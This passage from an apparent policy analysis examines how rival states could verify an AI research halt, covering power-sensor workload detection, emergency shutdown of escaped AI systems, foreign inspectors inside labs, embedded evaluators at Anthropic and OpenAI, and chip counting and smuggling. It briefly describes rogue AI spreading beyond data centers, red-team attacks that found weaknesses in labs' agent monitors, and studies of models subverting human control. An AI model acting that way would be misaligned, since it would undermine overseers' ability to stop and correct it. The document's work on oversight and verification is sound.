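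Power sensors could fill some of the gaps, because a chip's power use depends on the work it is doing. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) distinguished training, inference and non-AI work on a single Nvidia H200 chip with 97 percent accuracy, including on models that were new to the classification program. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) told training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, using readings that nine types of chip report about themselves. Those readings are convenient, but B controls the machines that report them. Both methods were also much less accurate against some deliberate attempts to disguise the work, although Gargiulo and Kulp recovered most of the lost accuracy with an additional test.

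Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that one H200 drew while idle and while running inference. He then had a program flag anything that didn't look like those recordings, so it needed no examples of cheating. The program caught all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among declared inference on the test day, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity.

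Kimpson's method depends on honest recordings. If B did some training while the inspectors were making them, the program could later miss hidden training without any sign of trouble. Inspectors would need to witness the recordings, repeat them over several days and regularly test the program on known training work. An alarm means only that the chip did something B hadn't declared, which might be harmless. The test used one chip and one small model. If each of 100,000 chips raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would have about 11,000 an hour to explain.

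Even if all these tools worked perfectly, someone would have to decide which permitted work counts as AI research. Rerunning an agent's session might prove that a certain model wrote a certain piece of code, but it wouldn't show whether the code was for a bank's website or for B's next training method. An inspector who read enough to find out would probably learn things B has good reason to keep secret.

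### How far the technical checks can be trusted

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to describe six layers of verification:

1. Security features built into AI chips, which could record what each chip does.
2. Network taps, which would capture the data that chips exchange.
3. Analog sensors, such as power meters, used together with reruns of declared work.
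4. Programs that encourage whistleblowers to come forward.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. Spying by national intelligence agencies.

They call the layers largely independent and think a complete version of any one could verify compliance. But they expect that people could still get around the three technical layers until research and infrastructure make substantial progress. Chip features require trust in the chipmakers. The strongest network taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chips, and sensors would probably need separate trusted computers to analyze their data. The other three layers need much less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. Whistleblowing, for instance, depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

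Barnett and colleagues sound more optimistic, giving their top readiness rating to data-center monitoring, including limits on connections and classification of workloads. They use that rating for measures that face no technological hurdles to being introduced. Baker and colleagues are concerned with whether a measure would withstand a state trying to defeat it, as is A. The 2026 power experiments are useful progress on sensors, but they don't yet amount to a tested system for 100,000 chips.

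The Baker framework is also limited in a crisis by its scope. It covers the use of thousands of chips over several months, which gives outsiders time to collect evidence from many sources, but A might be worrying about what B could do in five weeks.

### Emergency shutdown

Barnett and colleagues also consider emergencies, such as an AI system that has escaped its developers' control or a large cyberattack carried out with AI. They list four kinds of preparation:

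- Authorities would find the hardware on which a rogue system is running, for instance by tracing its internet address.
- Services such as cloud providers, banks and online job sites would check that their customers are real people or known businesses, which would make it harder for the system to spread and gain resources.
- As a last resort, governments might shut down parts of the power grid, or use cyberweapons or electromagnetic pulses to disable computers over a wide area.
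- Stock markets, power grids and supply chains would have circuit breakers, so that one failure didn't set off others.

They think shutting down an AI system confined to data centers is technically fairly straightforward, while shutting down one that has spread across personal computers may be impossible. So B can credibly offer to switch off a system it has kept in its own buildings, but if copies have leaked, it may no longer be able to offer a complete halt.

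These measures would help a government stop an AI system, but they weren't designed to convince a rival that it had stopped. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) come closer to that in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which proposes a "Compute Pause Button". It would include hardware that shuts down large clusters remotely or automatically when they exceed an agreed limit. They acknowledge that some mechanisms requiring hardware changes aren't ready to deploy. B might also hesitate to install a switch that A could learn to operate, especially if A had just threatened to disable its data centers. Baker and colleagues suggest that any tool for enforcement as well as verification should require approval from several parties.

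### How quickly a halt can be undone

Barnett and colleagues want a halt to be reversible once people can be confident that AI is safe. Reversibility would also make a halt easier for B to offer in a crisis, because B would keep its chips, staff and saved models. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so B could resume an interrupted run close to where it stopped, possibly within hours of restoring power.

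For the same reason, a halt does little by itself to reduce B's future strength. Its main benefit to A is warning. Suppose B needed two more months of training to finish the model A feared. If cameras showed within an hour that B had broken the seals, A would have almost two months to respond. But if A feared agents that already existed, it would have far less time, because they could resume research the day the power returned.

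B could offer a halt that took longer to reverse, for example by removing the cables that join its chips into large clusters or by sending some of the chips to a third country. A would gain time, and B would give up some of the source of its strength, which is the kind of concession Fearon thought might calm a worried rival. B would also take a bigger risk, because it would recover more slowly if A broke its side of the bargain.

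Companies have halted work on their own, but have given foreign governments little to check. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach had forced the company to pause model training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." A company's announcement is even less reassuring to a rival state, which may suspect that the company's government wrote it.

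Americans disagree about pausing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, favors slowing down but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. The option to resume makes a pause easier to defend in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason not to offer much in return.

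## Foreign inspectors inside AI companies

Meters and seals can't show whether an AI agent is writing code for a bank or for B's next training method, but a person inside the company might be able to tell. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published by AI Frontiers in August 2026, sets out a plan for the United States and China to place inspectors in each other's leading AI companies. It calls the plan whole-lab inspection and credits the idea to Dan Hendrycks, who also helped devise Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

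The inspectors could walk around offices and data centers and question staff. They could also read the company's internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, much as its head of information security can, but they could not change or operate anything. Most AI companies reportedly already record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and save logs of their experiments. Inspectors would therefore need accounts on existing systems more than new equipment.

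### Checking a ban on autonomous AI research

Suppose B promises that its AI systems will stop doing research on their own, and A's inspectors arrive at a company that runs 200,000 chips. They first need a version of the promise that they can check. AI Frontiers suggests limiting how long agents may work without a person, monitoring how many chips the company uses to run its models internally, and barring AI systems from starting training runs or authorizing releases.

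A large unapproved training run would be hard to hide from inspectors who checked the biggest jobs on a company's chips. They would start with the log of jobs and rank the week's jobs by size. If the 50 largest took up 80 percent of the chips, a small team could review each one by finding out who started it, reading the code and the messages about it, and judging whether its purpose was to make AI more capable. They could also go to the servers named in the log and check that those machines were running that job.

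Research agents would be easier to miss because each one uses so little computing power. If a quarter of the remaining 40,000 chips (20 percent of the total) ran agents, at ten agents to a chip, the company would be running 100,000 agents, and none would appear among the 50 largest jobs. So the inspectors would also have to add up the small jobs by team or project and compare the totals with the agreed limit.

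Inspectors would then check whether people were supervising the agents. A company could obey a time limit on paper by having an engineer press "continue" every hour, but the inspectors would see in the work logs how often that happened. An engineer who approved 400 sessions in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, and the inspectors could reasonably conclude that nobody was supervising the agents.

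Finally, the inspectors would question staff. They might ask two engineers separately to explain the same job, then compare the answers with each other and with the log. Asking people for a general impression is less useful. Anthropic surveyed its employees about their use of its models, and METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the framing and level of detail of its questions. Its own earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

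Choosing people at random would not work well either. If 40 of 1,000 employees knew about a banned project and inspectors interviewed 15 people at random, they would have a 46 percent chance of meeting at least one of the 40. If each of the 40 had a one-in-five chance of admitting it, the inspectors' chance of hearing about the project would fall to 11 percent. Inspectors would do better to interview people whose names appear on unusual log entries.

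### Whether existing tools are enough

An article in AI Frontiers argues that verification needs no new inventions. Skeptics of a slowdown worry that China could defeat technical monitoring by faking workloads, extracting keys from chips or flipping bits with a laser. The article responds that inspectors on site can do the job instead. This is partly right, because they would not have to rely on tamperproof chips. But inspectors who read a company's logs depend on those logs being complete, and a company that wanted to cheat could run the banned work on machines that feed a different log, or in an undeclared building.

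The companies' monitoring systems have weaknesses even when no government is trying to defeat them. METR's *Updates* describe two exercises from 2026. In the first, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In the second, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did much the same at OpenAI, with similar results.

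AI work may also be too fast for people to follow. If 10,000 agents each wrote 50 tokens a second, they would produce about 43 billion tokens a day. A person can read perhaps 160,000 tokens in eight hours, so reading it all would take about 270,000 inspectors.

The proposal would have AI do the reading, using either the company's own agents or outside systems that the inspectors trust. A would have reason to object to relying on B's AI to report on B, and B would have reason to object to letting A's AI search its most valuable files. They might agree on a model that anyone can download and examine, run on a computer that stays in the building, but it would probably be less capable than the agents it was checking.

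The inspectors could instead rely on limits they can check by counting. They could see that a company has used more chips than it was allowed without having to understand 100,000 conversations. But such a limit would also stop harmless work, such as fixing bugs. The inspectors would also have to start early, because AI Frontiers predicts that people could no longer oversee AI systems once an intelligence explosion was under way.

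### Evaluators who already work inside AI companies

The closest working examples come from American companies that have let in friendly outside evaluators. Until recently, outsiders often tested only finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this misses dangers that arise while a company is training a model or using it internally. Those are the stages A would worry about.

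*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reported that the team has six members, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues, and compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in certain narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

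METR published its first big assessment from inside Anthropic on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work began on August 12 and took just over eleven weeks. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

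Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader right than the one the company described in October. METR says in the assessment that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

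This is discouraging for A, because a skilled team with eleven weeks and a willing host still couldn't tell whether AI research was running slightly faster than before or three times as fast. Inspectors checking a ban would have an easier task, because they would look for violations instead of measuring the speed of research, but that speed is what A originally feared.

METR's access did reveal details that Anthropic had not made public. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2." In the private report that METR read, the company's central estimate was just under two, and it called a figure above two plausible (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models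 was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI followed in November with four outside organizations, named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, will have six people there for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists its questions, including whether training rewards models for subverting human control and whether they have tried to do so during internal use.
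- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It also has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring again.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

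OpenAI's terms are stricter than Anthropic's. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

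OpenAI also restricts evaluators' conversations with its staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees at all and none can read the company's internal message system. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

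Apollo Research may publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally vouches for the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's explanation quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable.

A foreign inspector on these terms would be close to useless, since the unreleased models are the ones A fears. The process would also be too slow for A. Altman made his promise on September 12, and Transluce's staff were due to start in early December, more than eleven weeks later, even though the parties were on good terms. A has given B two weeks.

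These arrangements are also friendly, which makes them weak evidence about how a rival's inspectors would fare. METR had reviewed Anthropic's work before, and for a 2025 review it received internal papers, written answers and interviews with key employees. The two organizations worry about many of the same dangers. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that they are much too close. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. He also thinks METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw.

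Gyges means this as a criticism of METR as a watchdog, but those ties probably help explain why Anthropic lets METR in. A Chinese inspector would have no such ties, and Anthropic would have to treat every question as a possible attempt at theft. The inspector would also have to consider that the records might be forged, which is a smaller worry for an evaluator the company invited. These examples show that a company can give outsiders desks and accounts and carry on working, but they provide almost no evidence on whether the outsiders would catch a lying government.

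A rival's inspectors might be better off than evaluators in one respect, because most of these redaction rules concern what evaluators may tell the public, and an inspector could report privately to a government. An agreement between states could also grant inspectors rights that no company has offered voluntarily.

### Trade secrets

Such rights would alarm B's companies. AI Frontiers argues that the companies have few secrets left to protect. Employees change jobs often, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on company message boards. States can bribe or coerce insiders, break into networks and tamper with hardware before delivery. On this view, if a country tried to race ahead, its methods would soon leak to its rival anyway.

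If theft were that easy, A might already know what B was doing, but inspectors could still be useful to A. Stolen memos can prove that a project exists, but not that there are no others. Inspectors with access to all of a company's records could come closer to proving that.

Complete access would also make it easier to steal a company's methods. A spy may bring home part of a method without knowing whether the company still uses it, whereas an inspector could read the current code and ask the engineers why it works. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between reassurance and exposure, and the commentary's claim that inspection wouldn't be much of a change seems too strong.

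Anthropic's behavior also suggests that other AI developers don't already have its confidential information, since it told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Chinese intelligence may know more than a competing company does, but under whole-lab inspection, Chinese officials would read the material that Anthropic showed METR and withheld from everyone else.

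Some precautions would help protect company secrets. The commentary doesn't list model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, among the things inspectors could read, and B could insist on keeping them out of reach. Inspectors could also be limited to a supervised room and barred from taking copies. But a useful training method may be simple enough for an inspector to remember, and searching inspectors as they leave wouldn't detect that.

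The inspectors would also become targets for spies. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and later someone systematically probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive in either case. An inspectorate that held the secrets of both countries' best AI companies would attract more determined attackers.

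### Getting the companies to agree

METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic wants it there. Inspectors from country A couldn't depend on the consent of a company in country B, which might withdraw it during a crisis. Country B's government would have to guarantee their access, by law if necessary.

Private American companies have hosted inspectors from a hostile state before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah owned by Hercules, a private company. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. But watching a gate is much less intrusive than reading a company's messages. Hercules was also a defense contractor and the government was a major customer, whereas AI companies have many other customers to worry about.

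In 1998 Congress passed a law that lets international inspectors into American chemical plants, with a warrant if the owner refuses. The United States would probably need a similar law for AI companies, and Congress would be very unlikely to pass one during a two-week ultimatum. China could probably order its companies to cooperate much sooner.

Employees would need protection too. An engineer who spoke freely to a rival country's inspectors might fear being prosecuted for espionage after the inspectors left. Even OpenAI's evaluators, who come from friendly organizations, have to ask before talking to some employees.

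If a government refuses access or later withdraws it, AI Frontiers suggests deterrence through export controls, sabotage of key chip suppliers and cyberattacks on training runs. Those measures would put A and B back where the crisis started.

### Who the inspectors would be

States in bilateral treaties have mostly inspected each other. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used an Uppsala University database to analyze 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. The parties used an international institution's inspectors 4.9 percent of the time in bilateral treaties and 47.4 percent of the time in multilateral ones.

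Two states can organize visits to each other, but a hundred states would struggle to do so. A neutral institution's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Institutions use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. All ten clauses in the database that forbid interfering with national technical means, and all seven that forbid concealment, are in bilateral treaties. An American–Chinese deal with such clauses would rule out the kind of concealment that Mazarr recommends for AI facilities.

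Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new multilateral organization for AI, with continuous monitoring as its main tool and on-site visits as a backup. They would model it partly on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has about 100 inspectors. That may suit a lasting treaty, but A and B would have to use existing personnel, either their own officials or experts lent by a country both trust.

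Suitable people are scarce. Inspectors at the chemical weapons organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons organization already loses expertise because it limits staff to seven years. In a crisis, pay would be a minor problem for a superpower considering an attack, since 30 inspectors at $1 million each would cost $30 million a year. It would be harder to find 30 people who understood the work and whom the inspected company would tolerate, because the best candidates would often have worked for its competitors or hope to.

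Instructions for AI inspectors would go out of date because AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months. The chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed. AI inspectors would also need to use much more judgment than chemical weapons inspectors, because AI chips have many civilian uses and sarin has none.

### Why states rarely demand challenge inspections

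A treaty could give A the right to demand a challenge inspection without waiting for B to offer one. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members this right, and a member can't lawfully refuse the visit, but none used it in the convention's first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say formal challenge inspections tend to go unused when the violator has a great power as a patron, because some state has to be willing to make the accusation. They don't give figures, but the explanation is plausible. An accuser also risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing.

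In an AI standoff, the suspected violator would probably be a great power. The accusing state, A, would have less to lose by demanding an inspection because it has already made its accusation, but no treaty entitles it to one. The chemical weapons inspection rules would also be too slow to copy. They let the inspected state wait up to 108 hours after inspectors land before admitting them to the disputed site, and the accused state, B, could delete many files in that time.

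Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers, so that an unexplained anomaly in computing would prompt an inspection without any government having to accuse another. This could settle some suspicions before they led to ultimatums. It would work only if monitoring were already in place and both governments had agreed beforehand on what a normal pattern of computing looks like.

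## Counting chips to rule out a hidden project

Power meters, cable limits and foreign inspectors only work at sites that someone has identified. If B declares 40 data centers and inspectors find nothing wrong at any of them, A still can't rule out an undeclared 41st.

Undeclared work could happen inside a known data center, where inspectors can look for it by adding up chip-hours. Baker and colleagues note that it could also happen in hidden data centers or on large, scattered collections of chips. To rule those out, outsiders need to know how many chips B has in total.

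Chips are easier to count than algorithms or researchers because so few companies can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from MIRI, describes the supply chain. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

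### Drawing up the account

For B as a whole, compute accounting comes down to one sum:

unexplained chips = (made at home + imported + smuggled in) − (exported + destroyed) − (counted at declared sites)

Outsiders start counting chips from production and sales. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) is a public version of this count for Amazon, AMD, Google, Huawei and Nvidia, based partly on financial reports and company disclosures. Governments could demand the actual sales records of chipmakers, distributors and server makers. Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors check samples of these records instead of reading them all. They think even a classified project would probably have bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point.

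B then hands over a list of its chips with their locations, types and serial numbers, and inspectors visit the sites to count the chips. A can roughly check the list before anyone travels. For example, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts in *Huawei Horinger*. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. The estimate is based on satellite images, a model of the data center's cooling equipment and company disclosures.

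The remainder is the chips that inspectors can't match to a declared site. It may have an innocent explanation, since chips break, sit in boxes or change hands. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had a similar gap. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it cataloged the company's equipment. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the missing 50,000 are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, because most are newer models. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of them went to China.

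### How many chips there are

Leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by roughly the end of 2025. Customs and production data suggest that 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Those shares would give the United States about 14 million H100-equivalents and China about 2 million.

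These figures quickly become outdated. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than all the AI chips sold before then. If the American share has stayed the same, the United States will have roughly 30 million by the end of the year.

Even the better documented figures contain large errors. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* recorded a correction of about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of the world total, because the group had not subtracted Oracle's chips from a catch-all category. A 1 percent error in an American stock of 14 million H100-equivalents would be 140,000. Beijing would therefore find it hard to rule out a hidden American project by counting chips, even though American companies publish more about their purchases.

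ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. This includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which would matter to A but wouldn't appear in a count of buildings in China. A second ChinaTalk analysis infers the total from how much computing Chinese AI services use. The result depends on a guess about what share of all China's chips are busy at a given moment, somewhere between 10 and 30 percent, and changing the guess by one percentage point moves the total by about 186,000 H100-equivalents.

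#### Smuggling

Smuggling is the largest source of uncertainty about the number of chips from abroad. Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One estimate starts with indictments and news investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted from legitimate supply chains, most of them in two cases involving Megaspeed and the American server maker Supermicro. After looking at tax evasion and corporate fraud, Epoch AI guessed that about 25 percent of smuggling is detected, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by how much each one sells. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents.

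That agreement is encouraging, though some of the same chips may appear in both sets of evidence. Epoch AI averaged the two estimates, which alone makes the final range narrower than either original. Customs data offer a further clue, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports.

On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believes "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (NPR 2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), says that Nvidia had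 developed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling." He said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so.

Huang did not say how many chips had gone. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) calls that number the most important thing the hearings could have established and writes that Huang "could not, or would not" provide it. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. A chipmaker's sales records may therefore be of little use for finding out where its chips are now.

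Beijing could narrow the range by declaring its smuggled chips, but it would be admitting to having chips that Washington tried to keep from it, and perhaps exposing its suppliers. To get an honest count, Washington might have to promise not to punish anyone over the declared chips.

#### Chinese production

Outsiders agree fairly well on how many chips Huawei, China's leading designer, has made so far. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 800,000 and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates 805,000. For 2026, Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output, and Epoch AI thinks it could be 6 percent at most. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith 2026) cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei makes 1 to 2 percent as much as American producers.

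The 2026 figure comes mostly from counting memory. Epoch AI estimates that 750,000 of the chips would use a slower, more plentiful kind of memory and 430,000 would use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Most of the rest would use new Chinese high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis thinks China's main chip foundry could make far more processors than Huawei has been using. If so, an accuser who underestimated China's memory output could miss many finished chips. Other Chinese companies also design AI chips.

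### What 100,000 missing chips could do

Suppose B declares 1,000,000 chips and A estimates that it has 1,100,000. Suppose also that each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly an H100's speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and that a hidden project gets 35 percent of that in practice. In a day, the missing chips would perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 86,400 ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

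Epoch AI lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The missing chips would need about 165 days to match it. If A's ultimatum expires in two weeks, a run started today would be less than a tenth finished by then.

A can't take much comfort from that, because it doesn't know when the run started. A run that began five months ago would be nearly done. The 165 days also depend heavily on what the missing chips are and how well they work together:

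| Assumption | Days to reach 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s at 35 percent use | 165 |
| 100,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent use, the rate Scher and colleagues assume | 58 |
| 100,000 chips like the average Nvidia chip of 2026 | 42 |
| 100,000 chips like the average Huawei chip of 2026 | 280 |
| 210,000 H100s at 35 percent use | 79 |

The last row allows for error in A's estimate of 1,100,000 chips. If that estimate could be off by 10 percent either way, B might have anywhere from zero to 210,000 missing chips. The real uncertainty about China is greater. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips are 1.3 million H100-equivalents apart, enough in principle to do the whole run in under two weeks.

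B might not need a new training run. If it already had a model that could do AI research, it could copy the model to the hidden site and put agents to work on the first day, and a halt at every declared site would not slow them down. At ten agents per chip, 100,000 chips would run a million agents. Some chips would have to run the agents' experiments, but splitting the chips evenly would still leave 500,000 agents and 50,000 chips for experiments.

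Better algorithms would shorten the run too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the 165-day run would take 55 days after one year of progress and 18 days after two. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven on its own.

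These effects compound. If the hidden agents sped up research tenfold, B could make a year's progress in about five weeks, then train for 55 days, and finish after about 90 days instead of 165. A tenfold speedup is probably unrealistic for a project with so few chips, but B would also gain from this strategy with a smaller one.

### Looking for the missing chips

A would want to know where the 100,000 chips are. They would be hard to hide if they were all in one place. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data center in the world in September 2024 had that much computing power. Such a site would draw about 140 megawatts. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centers as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about data centers of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

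Satellites can pick out large buildings, electrical substations, transmission lines and waste heat. B could bury the transmission lines, but the digging would take a long time and be visible from above. It might instead hide chips in a building that already uses a lot of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to aluminum smelters. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list some other ways to cheat:

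- B could put the data center inside a power plant or underground, and release the heat into a large body of water.
- It could buy through shell companies to avoid notice by banks.
- It could use older or homemade chips, which don't appear in recent customs records.
- It could keep the number of people who know very small.

Cheating in several of these ways at once would be expensive and slow, so a project that B started in a panic would be easier to find than one it had planned for years.

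Hidden chips would need technicians, electricians, suppliers and researchers, and any of them might reveal what satellites can't detect. Wasil and colleagues propose paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties, and three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch received $83 million. Because a government could stop its citizens from contacting foreign inspectors, Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews.

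Whistleblowing is much more likely to expose a hidden project over a year than over two weeks. Suppose 500 people know about the project, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in any year. The chance that at least one reports it is over 99 percent in a year, but only about 18 percent in two weeks. If B chose its people carefully enough to cut each person's chance to 0.1 percent, those chances would fall to 39 percent and 2 percent. A whistleblower program that began before the crisis would be far more useful than one B offered as part of a way out of it.

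A's intelligence agencies don't need B's permission to watch it and may have been doing so for years. An intercepted message can also give inspectors an address, and checking one site is much easier than searching a country. But Baker and colleagues point out that intelligence is hard for third parties to verify. A may be unable to show its evidence without exposing a source, and then B can't rebut the accusation even if it is wrong.

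### Moving the chips into monitored sites

Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility under international monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. An unlisted cluster above the limit would be illegal in itself, so inspectors who found one wouldn't have to prove what it had been used for.

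Large data centers could stay where they are, under their present owners, with monitoring equipment and guards against theft. The owners of small clusters would generally have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could buy chips or subsidize electricity to encourage this. Each state would update its list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so B couldn't explain away 100,000 missing chips as scrap. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, and plants they couldn't monitor would have to stop production.

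The plan starts with the largest clusters. Its schedule follows how easy they are to find and how quickly each could reach 10²⁴ operations, the size at which the agreement would ban training runs:

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Deadline to register | Usefulness of satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
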